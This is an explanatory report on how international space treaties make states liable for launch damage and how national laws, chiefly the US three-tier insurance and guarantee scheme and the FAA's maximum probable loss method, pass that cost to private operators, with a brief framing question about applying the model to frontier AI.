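# How national space laws pass state liability to private operators, and whether the model suits frontier AI

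## Why does a state owe money when a private rocket causes damage?

Under international space law, a state must pay compensation when a rocket or satellite launched from its territory does damage in another country, even if a private company owned it. The rule comes from two United Nations treaties, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, which governments negotiated when they flew almost all rockets themselves. In 2024, by contrast, US commercial providers carried out 154 launches, nearly 60% of the world's total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

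Governments with launch industries manage this liability through the licences that companies need before they launch. The licence typically requires the company to buy insurance and cover losses up to some amount, and the state covers the rest. The arrangement may also suit other hazardous industries. These could include frontier AI, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if their home states ever become liable for harm those models cause abroad.

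### The 1967 treaty: supervising and paying

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each member state internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities". Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state (United Nations, 2002). The treaty had 116 member states at the start of 2024 (Secure World Foundation, 2025).

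The article was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space, and the United States wanted to allow it (Pedrazzi 2008, *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*). The article lets companies operate in space but makes a state responsible for what they do. This departs from general international law, under which a state is responsible for its own organs and for people acting on its behalf, but not automatically for what its companies do.

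Scholars disagree somewhat about how far the departure goes. On the prevailing reading, Article VI automatically attributes every private space activity to the company's state. Pedrazzi has argued for a milder reading, under which a state could avoid responsibility by showing that it had properly authorised and supervised the company. The treaty also doesn't define the "appropriate state", so the state where a company launches and the state of its nationality may both qualify. To be safe, most national space laws require a licence both for launches from the country's own soil and for launches that its nationals conduct elsewhere.

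Responsibility in this sense is mainly a duty to keep watch. *Droit spatial national* (Chassot, Wenker and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of seven European space laws for the Swiss government, likens it to a captain's responsibility for a ship and its passengers. Article VII covers payment, and its English text switches from "responsibility" to "liable" (the French text uses one word for both). It makes a state liable for damage that a space object causes to other states and their people if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A state that does any of these things is a launching state.

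One flight can have several launching states. If a German company buys a ride for its satellite on an American firm's rocket flying from New Zealand, New Zealand is a launching state because the rocket takes off from its territory, and the United States is one because the launch firm's activity counts as the state's own. Germany probably is one too, since Pedrazzi would treat a private customer's purchase as the home state "procuring" the launch. The status is also permanent. If the German company sold its satellite in orbit to a buyer in a fourth country, all three states would remain launching states for as long as the satellite stayed up, and they would have no say over the new owner unless their own laws gave them one.

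### The 1972 Liability Convention

The Liability Convention expands Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty into a working set of rules. The most important is Article II, which makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. Perry (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, a law review article on liability in space, notes that the accurate term is strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. If a spent rocket stage lands on a farm across the border, the farmer's government has to show that the stage caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The launching state's only defence is that gross negligence or deliberate conduct on the claimant's side caused the damage, and it loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

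In space, by contrast, a state whose satellite hits another state's is liable under Article III only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. Unlike the farmer, both states chose to be there. Fault is hard to prove in orbit because, as Pedrazzi notes, there is no clear standard of care. If debris from the collision falls on and damages a third country, both launching states are strictly liable to that country, and they divide the cost between themselves according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault.

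The Convention covers death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. On Perry's reading, it does not cover purely economic loss, so an airline that only had to reroute flights around falling debris would get nothing. It also excludes punitive damages. Compensation for covered damage has no cap. Article XII requires enough to restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage. If a flight has several launching states, each is liable for the whole amount. In the example above, the victim's government can collect everything from New Zealand and leave New Zealand to pursue the other two.

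Only a state can bring a claim, and only against another state. It must present the claim through diplomatic channels within one year, normally counted from the damage or from identifying the launching state. If a year of negotiation produces no settlement, either state can demand a three-member Claims Commission. The commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise the commission makes a recommendation, which they must "consider in good faith".

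The Convention protects only some of what lawyers call third parties, meaning people or states harmed by an activity in which they took no part. A launch company's customers and crew are not third parties, and the Convention does not cover them. It also excludes the launching state's own nationals. If a rocket launched from Texas destroys a Texan's roof, the owner is a third party but has to rely on American law.

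Canada has brought the only claim under the Convention in more than fifty years. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear power source, broke up over the Canadian north and scattered fragments, some lethally radioactive, across a vast uninhabited area. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, mostly the cost of finding and removing the pieces. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay about half without accepting liability. Lawyers argued about whether clean-up counted as property damage until 1992, when the UN adopted a non-binding resolution that compensation should include it. Cosmos 954 was a military satellite, and no state has yet had to pay another under the Convention for an accident that a private company caused.

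### What the treaties leave out

Suppose a company's rocket takes off from state A and wrecks a factory in state B. State B claims compensation from A, and A pays. The Convention covers in some detail how A may then share the cost with any other launching states, but it doesn't address whether A may recover the cost from the company. Pedrazzi observes that its text doesn't expressly mention private launches.

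The factory owner can still sue the company in an ordinary court, and Article XI preserves that route in the launching state's courts, provided that B does not pursue a Convention claim for the same damage at the same time. But under the Convention itself the company owes nothing. Perry thinks this is a tolerable way to compensate victims, since governments can pay, but bad in almost every other respect, because the liability puts no pressure on the party that could have prevented the accident and makes a party that could not prevent it pay.

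A state needs national law to recover the money from the operator. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration and use* (2013) treat this as optional. Space activities "should" require authorisation, but states "could consider" ways of seeking recourse from operators and "could" introduce insurance requirements. Many states have adopted such measures. Perry gives eight examples of countries whose governments can reclaim what they have paid: six in Europe, including the United Kingdom and Sweden, plus South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All seven laws that Chassot and colleagues compared provide for compulsory insurance. The United States wrote its own scheme in 1988, partly because of its exposure to liability under the treaties.

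Reinert, in a 2020 note in the *William & Mary Law Review*, warns that leaving this to each country encourages "flag states", by analogy with the countries where shipowners register to enjoy light regulation. The strict liability of the launching state gives countries a reason to avoid this, because a country that attracts launches with lax terms also faces claims for the damage they cause. Nobody knows how strong this deterrent is, since the only claim so far was for a few million dollars.

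### Insurance, repayment, cap and guarantee

Article VI already requires the state to authorise the activity, so the licence is the natural place to settle who pays. The operator is the company licensed to launch, control or return a space object.

A state can impose an operator's indemnity, which is the operator's legal duty to repay the state for claims the state has had to meet. The state enforces this duty by bringing a recourse claim against the operator to recover the compensation it has paid. It can recover only what the operator can pay, and a small launch firm that has just lost a rocket may not have much, so licences normally require liability insurance as well. Insurers will not sell unlimited cover, and an operator facing unlimited debt may struggle to find investors. This is the reason for a liability cap, which is the most an operator can have to pay for one event. Someone else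 must bear any loss above the cap. Under a state guarantee, the state promises to pay third-party claims above a set amount.

These tools work in layers. For example, a licence might require $100 million of insurance and cap the operator's liability at $150 million, with the state guaranteeing everything beyond that. These figures are invented, and real laws set them in quite different ways. The table shows who ends up paying in accidents of three sizes.

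| Loss to third parties | Insurer | Operator's own money | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60 million | nothing | nothing |
| $130 million | $100 million | $30 million | nothing |
| $400 million | $100 million | $50 million | $250 million |

In the $400 million accident, the state ends up paying $250 million whether the victims' government claims under the Convention or the victims sue the operator. Under the Convention, the launching state pays the full $400 million and then recovers $150 million from the operator, whose insurer covers $100 million of that. In a lawsuit, the operator and its insurer pay the first $150 million and the state's guarantee covers the other $250 million.

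Without insurance, the state can recover only what the operator can pay from its own funds. Without a cap, the operator owes $300 million on top of its insurance and may go bankrupt. The state then bears the shortfall if the claim is made under the treaty, and the victims bear it if they go to court. With a cap but no guarantee, the result depends on whom the cap binds. If it limits only what the state can reclaim, victims can still sue the operator for the full amount. If it also limits what victims can claim, those who go to court lose $250 million.

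Caps and guarantees can have limits of their own. Under British rules, the cap does not apply in some cases (UK Government, 2021). The American guarantee stops at $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, adjusted for inflation. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that China, France and Russia set no limit on theirs. A limit on the guarantee restricts what the state has promised at home but does not reduce what it owes under the treaty. If the guarantee in the example ended once total losses reached $300 million, a foreign government could still demand all $400 million from the launching state.

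Perry concludes that recourse against operators makes those who benefit from space activity bear its costs. If liability is capped, this is true only up to the cap. With a cap of $150 million or less, a $400 million accident costs the operator and its insurer the same as a $150 million accident, so liability gives the operator no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

### Two opposite meanings of "indemnity"

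"Indemnity" has opposite meanings in British and American discussions of launch liability. In British law the operator agrees to cover claims against the government, whereas in American usage the government covers claims against the operator. Cackley, testifying to Congress for GAO, said that federal payment of third-party claims after a launch accident, which requires Congress to vote the money, is "known as indemnification". An older statute on NASA's space vehicles, *42 USC 2458b*, allows agreements under which the United States "will indemnify the user" against third-party claims. The FAA (the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses US commercial launches) seems uneasy about the term, since its own report on sharing launch risk puts it in quotation marks in a heading.

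The international texts add to the confusion over the word "indemnification". Article V of the Liability Convention gives a launching state that has paid compensation a "claim for indemnification" against the other launching states, which involves no company. The General Assembly's recommendations mention "indemnification procedures" without specifying who indemnifies whom.

To keep the two promises distinct, this report calls the firm's promise to the state the operator's indemnity and the state's promise to pay above a cap the state guarantee, even where a statute uses other terms. A single licence can contain both, with the operator's indemnity applying up to the cap and the state guarantee above it.

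## How does US law split the cost of a launch accident?

American law splits the cost of a launch accident into three tiers. The operator's insurance pays first. The federal government then covers any excess up to a ceiling, if Congress appropriates the money. The operator is responsible for any damage above the ceiling. Congress adopted this scheme in 1988 for five years and has extended it ten times.

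### Why Congress changed the 1984 Act

The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 required companies to hold a licence from the Department of Transportation and to buy whatever liability insurance the department considered necessary given US treaty obligations. The Act gave the department no method for choosing the amount. According to the FAA's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002), a study that Congress requested, even an insured operator remained potentially liable for all third-party damage, and the government could require it to contribute to claims under the treaties.

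Few companies had reason to worry about this at first, because most owners of commercial satellites relied on NASA to launch them. That changed after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 and the Reagan administration took commercial payloads off the shuttle. Private American rocket companies could now compete for the business, but the European company Arianespace won most of it while the shuttle was out of service. By November 1988 the department had not issued any launch licences.

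Private launch companies also needed the federal launch ranges, and the Air Force set strict terms for using them. Its model agreement of January 1988 required the company to accept third-party liability up to the maximum insurance available and to repay the government for any such claims. The Air Force also reserved the right to pursue the company for anything the United States owed under international law. It later softened its position and let ordinary law govern claims above the insured amount.

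Launch companies told Congress at hearings in 1987 and 1988 that they had to "bet the company" on each launch or stay out of the business. The US government had covered its contractors against catastrophic claims when it bought launches for itself, and European, Soviet and Chinese governments still did the same for the companies' competitors. The companies wanted terms like those NASA had given shuttle customers. NASA typically required $500 million of liability insurance for a single payload, or $750 million shared among the owners of several payloads, and could cover claims above that. Its customers agreed not to sue NASA or each other over damage to their own property.

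Some insurers objected to a $500 million cap on the insurance that companies would have to buy. They argued that if the market could offer more at a reasonable price, the cap would stop it from developing, put more of the risk on taxpayers and discourage companies from buying extra cover. The companies replied that a cap would relieve a strained market and give it time to grow.

An insurance broker, Alexander & Alexander, told the Senate that the space insurance market was strained mainly because there were so few launches, although insurers had also lost heavily on space in the late 1980s and prices were volatile. An insurer with a million cars on its books can predict next year's claims fairly well. At the time, people expected only 20 to 30 internationally competed launches a year, far too few for that kind of prediction.

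Others doubted the government should step in at all. Joel Greenberg, the president of Princeton Synergetics, testified that a state guarantee by itself had no bearing on competitiveness, since foreign governments supported their launchers in many other ways. The Reagan administration also opposed the guarantee, preferring to cap damages for non-economic harm and have the industry pool its insurance. Critics answered that there were too few launch companies to fund a pool, and the Congressional Research Service largely agreed in June 1988. Bill Nelson, who chaired the House subcommittee, thought changing the law on damages was too controversial to help the industry soon.

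Congress passed the guarantee in November 1988, along with the $500 million ceiling. The administration, which had objected, did win an expiry date. The first proposal was ten years, and the two sides settled on five. When the FAA wrote detailed rules for the scheme in 1998, it said the scheme would help American companies compete by protecting them from catastrophic losses, and would limit the government's own exposure, including under the treaties.

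### The first tier: insurance

The scheme is now in Title 51 of the U.S. Code. Section 50914 requires an operator to buy insurance up to the maximum probable loss (MPL) or show that it could otherwise pay that much. The MPL is the FAA's estimate of the largest loss reasonably expected from the launch. The FAA sets one amount for claims by third parties and another for damage to government property.

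By law, the FAA can't require more than $500 million in coverage for third-party claims or more than $100 million for government property. If the world insurance market doesn't offer that much at reasonable cost, the requirement falls to the most it does offer. Unlike the guarantee in the second tier, these ceilings don't rise automatically with inflation. The Secretary of Transportation is supposed to review them every year, but they haven't changed since 1988, when $500 million was worth more than $1.3 billion in today's money.

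The operator's insurance policy must also protect other parties that a victim might sue. If a rocket falls on a harbour because a valve failed, the harbour's owner might sue the launch company, the valve maker, the satellite's owner and the government that ran the launch range. Section 50914 therefore requires the policy to cover the government and its contractors, the operator's contractors and customers, and the customers' contractors, at no cost to the government. Until September 2028, it must also cover passengers, whom the law calls "space flight participants". The FAA's 2002 study notes that this broad coverage helps attract component suppliers, who might otherwise refuse to work on a launch.

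The definition of "third party" is slightly odd. Federal employees who work on a launch count as third parties, so they can claim against the operator's insurance policy even though their employer is taking part in the launch. Employees of the operator and its customers do not count as third parties.

Under the FAA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility*, the insurer has to pay from the first dollar, unless the operator has set aside money to cover a deductible. It has to pay even if the operator has gone bankrupt or failed to pay the premium. After paying, it can't sue the other insured parties to get its money back, except over wilful misconduct by the government.

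The required insurance does not last long, however. For an orbital launch, it ends 30 days after the payload separates or 30 days after ignition, whichever is later. Once it ends, the government's guarantee applies from the first dollar of loss, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*. A used rocket stage can stay in orbit for years before it falls. If one falls in its third year and destroys houses, the victims or the operator depend on Congress for all of the money.

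The guarantee also covers losses from the first dollar if they come from a risk that insurers usually exclude. The FAA does not decide in advance which exclusions are usual. The operator must certify that it could not buy cover for the risk at a reasonable price.

The operator insures government property up to the required amount, and the government gives up any claim above that unless the operator's wilful misconduct caused the damage. Congress doesn't have to vote on this waiver, because the government is only absorbing its own loss.

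### Cross-waivers

The third-party insurance covers only harm to outsiders. For losses among the participants, every licence must require a cross-waiver, an agreement by everyone involved in a launch to bear their own losses and not sue each other. If the faulty valve destroyed a $300 million satellite instead of a harbour, the satellite's owner couldn't sue the launch company or the valve maker, even if one of them was careless. The owner would have to rely on whatever insurance it had bought for the satellite.

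The launch company signs the waiver with its customers and contractors, who must get the same waiver from their own contractors. The government signs if it or its contractors are involved in the launch, but it gives up only claims above the insurance the company had to buy.

A company can't sign away its workers' right to sue, so each company instead agrees to cover the other participants for injuries to its own employees. If a technician at the satellite company is hurt and sues the launch company, the satellite company bears the cost.

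The waivers considerably reduce the insurance that participants need. Without them, each participant would need a liability policy against claims from all the others. According to the FAA's study, these policies would use up some of the limited cover available for space. The waivers do not protect anyone from claims over wilful misconduct.

### The second and third tiers: the guarantee and what lies above it

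Section 50915 of the U.S. Code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, sets out the state guarantee. It covers claims above the required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1 January 1989. The statute doesn't name a price index. The FAA put the amount at $2.2 billion in 2001 dollars. Consumer prices are now about 2.7 times their January 1989 level, so the guarantee is worth roughly $4 billion in 2026.

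The government pays claims that third parties have won or settled against the operator, its contractors and customers, or the customers' contractors. Reasonable legal costs count towards the total. The government can't pay any part of a claim that results from the operator's wilful misconduct. The statute doesn't exclude negligence, even gross negligence, so careless operators are covered too. The guarantee doesn't apply to launches under an experimental permit, which the FAA issues for reusable suborbital rockets. Permit holders have to buy insurance and cover any liability above it themselves.

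The third tier is any cost beyond the guarantee. Whoever is legally liable, usually the operator, must pay it, and no law requires them to hold insurance for it. An operator that hasn't bought extra cover pays from its own assets, and the victims bear whatever it can't pay.

The $500 million figure caps only the insurance that a launch company must carry. US law sets no limit on what a court can order the company to pay, and the government's guarantee is the company's only protection above its insurance.

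### A guarantee that depends on Congress

Section 50915 does not set any money aside. The government pays only to the extent that Congress has already appropriated funds or passes a law to pay the claims. The procedure after a large accident goes as follows:

1. If claims are likely to exceed the required insurance, the Secretary of Transportation surveys the damage and reports to Congress.
2. Once a court determination indicates that total liability may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The plan gives the total value of the claims, recommends where to find the money and includes any legislation needed.
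3. Congress votes on a joint resolution approving the plan. The Senate must consider the plan within 60 days of continuous session. If the committee holds on to the resolution for more than 20 days, a senator who supports it can move to take it out of the committee's hands. Floor debate lasts at most ten hours, and senators can't amend the resolution.
4. If the resolution becomes law, the Secretary pays the claims. The Secretary can withhold an amount as unreasonable, but not if a court has finally decided it.

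The 90 days run from the court determination, not the accident, so a plan could arrive years after the damage. The statute sets no timetable for the House of Representatives and does not require either chamber to approve the plan.

For this reason *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"*, a lawyer's post on the Ground Based Space Matters blog, argues that "indemnification" is the wrong word for the scheme, because an indemnity guarantees protection against a loss and Congress has only offered to hold a vote. The post gives the example of a foreign company that launches from the United States with $100 million of insurance and causes more than $1 billion of damage. The President would have to submit a plan, but Congress might not want to spend public money on a foreign company's accident. The author does not know why the industry likes the provision so much, but suggests that forcing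 the executive branch to ask for the money may be better than nothing.

In the FAA's 2001 consultations, launch companies complained that foreign competitors had guarantees without caps, expiry dates or appropriation conditions, but they still wanted to keep the US guarantee. The FAA expected social and political pressure to produce quick settlements after an accident. That seems plausible if a rocket hits an American city, but less so if the victims are foreign or the operator is unpopular.

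If Congress refuses to pay, victims who have won in court can still collect from the operator until its assets run out. Foreign governments can still claim in full from the United States under the Liability Convention.

Another problem is that the guarantee rises with inflation, but section 50915 separately caps the compensation plan for a single event at $1.5 billion, with no mention of inflation. The two limits were practically the same in 1989 and are now about $2.5 billion apart.

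For example, suppose an operator has $200 million of insurance and courts award victims $3.2 billion. The $3 billion excess is well within the guarantee of roughly $4 billion, but the President can ask for only half of it in the plan. Congress could pass a separate law for the other $1.5 billion, though the Senate's fast procedure would not apply. Without that law, the operator still owes the $1.5 billion.

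### Can the government recover its money from the operator?

As written, the two sections protect the government mainly by including it on the operator's insurance policy. If a foreign state makes a $150 million claim against the United States and the operator has a $200 million policy, the insurer covers the government's liability. Neither section expressly lets the government recover from the operator what it pays above the policy limit. (Agencies must separately collect what operators owe for damage to the agencies' own property.) Perry's eight examples of countries that can reclaim what they pay on foreign claims do not include the United States, which is correct as far as the statute's express terms go.

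The FAA has nevertheless created something close to a recourse claim through regulation and contract. The agency relies on section 50914(e), which instructs the Secretary to require "other assurances" that protect the government from liability for launches involving its facilities or personnel. Under that heading, the FAA's template cross-waivers, published in *Reciprocal Waiver of Claims Requirements* (2024), include a clause in which the operator agrees to indemnify the United States for claims of injury or property damage from the launch, regardless of fault, although the scheme is better known for its state guarantee. The standard agreement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) had nearly identical wording.

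The clause has exceptions that follow the tiers:

| Part of the loss | Does the operator have to repay the government? |
|---|---|
| Up to the required insurance | Yes, regardless of fault |
| Within the guarantee | No, if the claim is payable under section 50915 |
| Above the guarantee | Yes, unless the operator is not itself liable for the claim |

Wilful misconduct by the government is another exception, whatever the size of the loss. Under the FAA's regulations, too, buying insurance does not relieve an operator of "ultimate responsibility" for losses that the United States sustains from the launch, with the same exceptions.

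Within the guarantee, the operator escapes repayment only for claims that are "payable" under section 50915, and claims do not seem to be payable if Congress never votes the money. If Congress refused to help, an operator could therefore owe the victims who sued it and also have to repay the government for any claims the government had paid.

Read literally, section 50915 may never cover treaty claims. It has the government pay successful claims against the operator and the other participants, but a foreign state's claim under the Convention is against the United States. If the section doesn't apply, the operator would have to reimburse the government for the claim. The FAA doesn't seem to expect this. Its 2002 study described the government as protected against treaty claims up to the MPL, which implies that the government would bear the next part of the cost. No claim has yet tested the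 wording.

The government may have to pay for damage above the guarantee because the United States is strictly liable to foreign states for damage on the ground, while the operator may not be. Federal law doesn't classify launching as an "ultrahazardous" activity, the category that normally brings strict liability in American courts. If a $6 billion accident happened without negligence, the United States could owe foreign states the full amount even though the operator owed nothing under American law. The exception for operators with no liability of their own would then leave the government to pay the amount above the guarantee as well.

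The indemnity may also not cover every launch. The FAA requires this agreement only if the government or its contractors are involved, or if there is government range property to insure, and section 50914(e) has a similar limit. A company that launched from its own site without federal help might never sign it. The general rule about ultimate responsibility would still apply, but it only preserves a responsibility and does not specify its source or how the government would enforce it. Operators can also propose their own wording, since the FAA accepts forms other than its template.

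Federal agencies can't restore the old Air Force terms through a contract for the use of a launch range. Once an operator has met the FAA's insurance and waiver requirements, those requirements override any terms in the contract on the same subjects.

### Ten extensions

The guarantee applies to a licence if the FAA receives a complete and valid application by a certain date. Congress has moved that date ten times.

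| Law passed | Applications received by |
|---|---|
| November 1988 | 31 December 1993 |
| November 1992 | 31 December 1999 |
| October 1999 | 31 December 2000 |
| October 2000 | 31 December 2001 |
| November 2000 | 31 December 2004 |
| November 2004 | 31 December 2009 |
| December 2009 | 31 December 2012 |
| January 2013 | 31 December 2013 |
| January 2014 | 31 December 2016 |
| November 2015 | 30 September 2025 |
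| December 2024 | 30 September 2028 |

Congress extended the guarantee with little controversy in 1992, but by 1999 members disagreed about whether a maturing industry still needed it and could agree on only one more year. In 2000 Congress added one year in October and three more a few days later, and ordered the FAA's study to inform the next decision. The FAA's industry advisory committee asked Congress to abolish the expiry date or at least set it ten years ahead. In 2015, Congress extended the guarantee by nearly ten years.

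The guarantee expired for new applications at the end of 2012 and again at the end of 2013, and Congress renewed it about two weeks later each time. The gaps probably did little harm. Licences kept the guarantee if their applications had arrived before the deadline, and applications that arrived during a gap also qualified because each new law replaced the old date with a later one.

Section 5702 of Public Law 118-159, the annual defence bill, contains the latest extension, which moved the date by three years, SpaceNews reported in December 2024. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a copy of section 50915 updated in April 2026, gives the current date of 30 September 2028. The Government Publishing Office's copy, stamped September 2024, still gives the old date of 30 September 2025.

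The FAA's regulations also still give the date as 2025 in the provisions on space flight participants, but they add "unless public law modifies the limitation", and Public Law 118-159 has modified it. An operator that applies for a licence by 30 September 2028 keeps the guarantee for launches under that licence, even after that date. If Congress lets the provision lapse, a company that applies later would still have to insure up to the maximum probable loss (MPL), and would bear any liability above that itself.

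## How does the US regulator decide how much insurance a launch needs?

The FAA bases the insurance requirement on its estimate of the maximum probable loss (MPL). GAO found that, for licences active in January 2012, the third-party MPL averaged about $99 million and ranged from about $23 million to $267 million. The FAA has changed parts of its method since then, but it still values a casualty at $3 million, as it did in 1988.

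### How unlikely a loss must be before it stops counting

The MPL is the largest loss that the FAA considers likely enough to count, and the operator insures that amount. Under the agency's rules, in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, a loss to third parties counts if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening on that launch. A loss of government property counts only if the chance is at least 1 in 100,000. The FAA doesn't expect operators to insure against every possible accident, such as a rocket falling on a full stadium.

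The smaller the threshold, the more insurance the operator needs, because rarer and larger accidents are counted. Injuries to government staff working on the launch, and to people working for other organisations on the same site, fall under the looser 1 in 100,000 test. The FAA's reason is that government personnel accept more risk than the public does.

The FAA chose the 1 in 10 million threshold so that operators would still need liability insurance, rather than deriving it from claims data. When it proposed the rule in 1996, it put the chance of a third-party casualty from a launch at a federal range at no more than about 1 in a million. If it had used that number as the threshold, no third-party loss would have counted, the MPL would have been zero and operators would have needed no liability insurance, which the FAA did not believe Congress had intended.

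### From flight plan to dollar figure

The operator first describes the launch to the FAA. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Renews Financial Checks for Licensed Space Launch Companies*, the description must cover the mission, the trajectory, the sequence and timing of staging, where spent parts will land, the launch site, the vehicle with its motors and propellants, the payload and the flight safety system. An operator can reuse data from an earlier launch if it certifies that they still apply.

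The FAA must then issue the MPL within 90 days of receiving everything it asked for. It must also consult any federal agency whose people or property are at risk, and warn the operator if this may cause a delay. It can revise the figure at any time until the launch is complete.

In July 2023 the FAA outlined its method to an industry committee that it had set up to review the insurance rules. The committee's report, the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), reproduces the outline, which comes to roughly this:

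1. List the feasible ways the launch could fail, including where the vehicle would be and how its debris would scatter, and estimate the probability of each.
2. Work out how many people would be exposed to the debris and where, and what the exposed buildings are worth.
3. Use physical models to estimate the casualties and the property damage from each accident. A casualty is a person with a serious injury or worse, and the models treat people indoors and outdoors separately.
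4. Multiply the casualties by $3 million.
5. Simulate a large number of accidents at random, which gives a range of losses and the likelihood of each.
6. Read off the loss at each probability threshold.

The FAA sets the amount of insurance separately for the period before flight and for the flight itself, and no single piece of software calculates it. For equipment close to the pad, the chance of a hit and some data on the structure may be enough. The FAA runs the full simulation only where it needs more precision.

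Casualties usually matter much more than property damage. The FAA told the committee that casualties determine about 80% of third-party insurance requirements for flight, and close to 100% of those for the period before flight.

### A worked example

Suppose a rocket's flight could harm third parties in only four ways. The probabilities, casualties and property losses below are invented, and a real simulation would produce thousands of outcomes.

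| Accident | Chance per launch | Casualties | Property damage | Total at $3 million per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris hits a farm | 1 in 200,000 | 1 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Debris hits a ferry | 1 in 1 million | 10 | $3 million | $33 million |
| A stage hits a factory | 1 in 5 million | 30 | $10 million | $100 million |
| A stage hits a full stadium | 1 in 50 million | 200 | $50 million | $650 million |

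The chance of losing $100 million or more is the chance of the factory accident plus that of the stadium accident, about 1 in 4.5 million. That is above the threshold of 1 in 10 million, so the $100 million loss counts. The chance of losing $650 million is only 1 in 50 million, so that loss doesn't count. The MPL is therefore $100 million, and if the stage did hit the stadium, the operator would need Congress to cover the other $550 million.

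The regulator sets the insurance requirement for government property the same way, but with the looser threshold. If a pad explosion costing $40 million had a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening and one costing $90 million had a 1 in 500,000 chance, the operator would need $40 million of insurance.

Now suppose the FAA has set the casualty value too low. The stage hits the factory, and the victims' claims average $8 million, which is about what $3 million in 1988 is worth today. The total is $250 million, but the insurance covers only $100 million. Taxpayers pay the remaining $150 million if Congress appropriates the money. Otherwise, the operator pays it.

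Overestimating the MPL costs the operator money on every launch. If the FAA's model predicted 60 casualties in the factory when the right number was 30, the MPL would be $190 million instead of $100 million. Brokers told GAO in 2012 that liability cover cost about 1% of the insured amount or less, so the extra $90 million might add up to $900,000 to the cost of a launch. A small launcher would find that harder to absorb than a large one, because insurance makes up a bigger share of its costs.

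### GAO's criticisms

Until 2016 the FAA estimated the casualties from a single accident rather than simulating a range of accidents. It multiplied that number by $3 million and added a flat 50% for property, regardless of what buildings were under the flight path. For 30 casualties, this would have given $90 million plus $45 million, or $135 million.

Two firms that model catastrophes for insurers told GAO in 2012 that the FAA was working in the wrong order by estimating casualties first and deriving property losses from them. Insurers normally estimate the damage to buildings first and then the casualties, because a building that collapses hurts far more people than one that loses its windows. They also simulate tens of thousands of events. A 2007 review by the FAA and outside consultants had already advised against deriving property losses from casualties, since an accident can hurt few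 people and still do very expensive damage.

FAA officials replied that their method erred on the side of caution. They said it had always produced a higher figure than the alternatives they compared it with, some of which used property values near launch sites. GAO could not check this because nobody had documented the comparisons. The officials also doubted, reasonably, that finer modelling would help much when the accident probabilities were rough estimates. The experts GAO consulted disagreed about whether anyone could model launch accidents credibly. One suggested that such models didn't exist because the government's guarantee had left insurers with no need to build them.

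Congress told the Department of Transportation in 2015 to re-examine the method and asked GAO to assess the result. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) sets out what the FAA's contractors found:

| Part of the calculation | Contractors' finding | FAA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Number of casualties | Probably too high, and based on an unrealistic accident | Simulation of many accidents from April 2016 |
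| Property damage | Too high in some cases, too low in others | A smaller percentage added for property |
| Value of a casualty | Probably too low, and based on outdated information | No change |

Before 2016 the FAA counted too many casualties and set too low a cost for each one, so the errors partly cancelled out. It then corrected the count but not the cost. Both changes it made tended to reduce the insurance that operators had to buy, so the low cost figure now has less to offset it. GAO concluded that the government might be carrying more risk than Congress intended.

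The casualty value was the hardest of the three to fix. A contractor looked at several ways of improving it and found significant limitations in each. But GAO attributed the delay mainly to the FAA putting other work first, such as reviewing licence applications.

GAO's follow-up report, *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), found that the FAA had not reconsidered its probability thresholds after changing the method. If a new model predicts fewer people in the path of the debris, the same 1 in 10 million threshold requires less insurance, and some of the risk moves to the government without anyone deciding that it should.

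The FAA had also not estimated how its changes would affect premiums or the government's liability, and it had consulted industry and insurers only to a limited extent. It had two modelling tools, one thorough but laborious and the other unsuitable for some launches, and no guidance on when to use each. The Department of Transportation accepted all of GAO's recommendations. The FAA then put the work off until it next revised Part 440, the section of its rules that covers insurance.

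### What the industry committee recommended in 2024

The FAA set up the committee in March 2023 to prepare for that revision. Its 29 voting members included SpaceX, Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and United Launch Alliance, several insurers and brokers, launch site operators, and a few academics and non-profits.

The most important recommendation was to relax the third-party threshold from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. In the worked example, this would exclude the factory as well as the stadium and reduce the required insurance from $100 million to $33 million.

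The committee argued that the FAA chose the present threshold in 1996 to make sure that operators bought some insurance, whatever the actual risk. The original worry, that a threshold of 1 in a million would bring the MPL down to zero, no longer seems to apply. When the committee asked the FAA to test this looser threshold on current missions, the agency answered that it was unlikely to produce negligible MPLs.

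The top layer of insurance also looks like very poor value on the FAA's probabilities. In the worked example, the insurer would pay out on the layer between $33 million and $100 million only after a factory or stadium accident, so its expected payout on that layer is about $15 per launch. At 1% of the cover, the premium for the layer would be $670,000. Insurers evidently don't price launches as if they trusted odds of 1 in 4.5 million, and they also need to be paid for holding enough capital to meet a large claim.

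Two of the committee's other arguments are weaker. It noted that the FAA's safety rules already limit the risk to any individual member of the public to 1 in a million per launch, and that using the same number for the insurance threshold would be clearer. But the safety limit concerns the chance that a particular person is hurt, while the insurance threshold concerns the chance that total losses pass a certain sum. The committee accepted that they measure different things, and there is no obvious reason for them to be equal.

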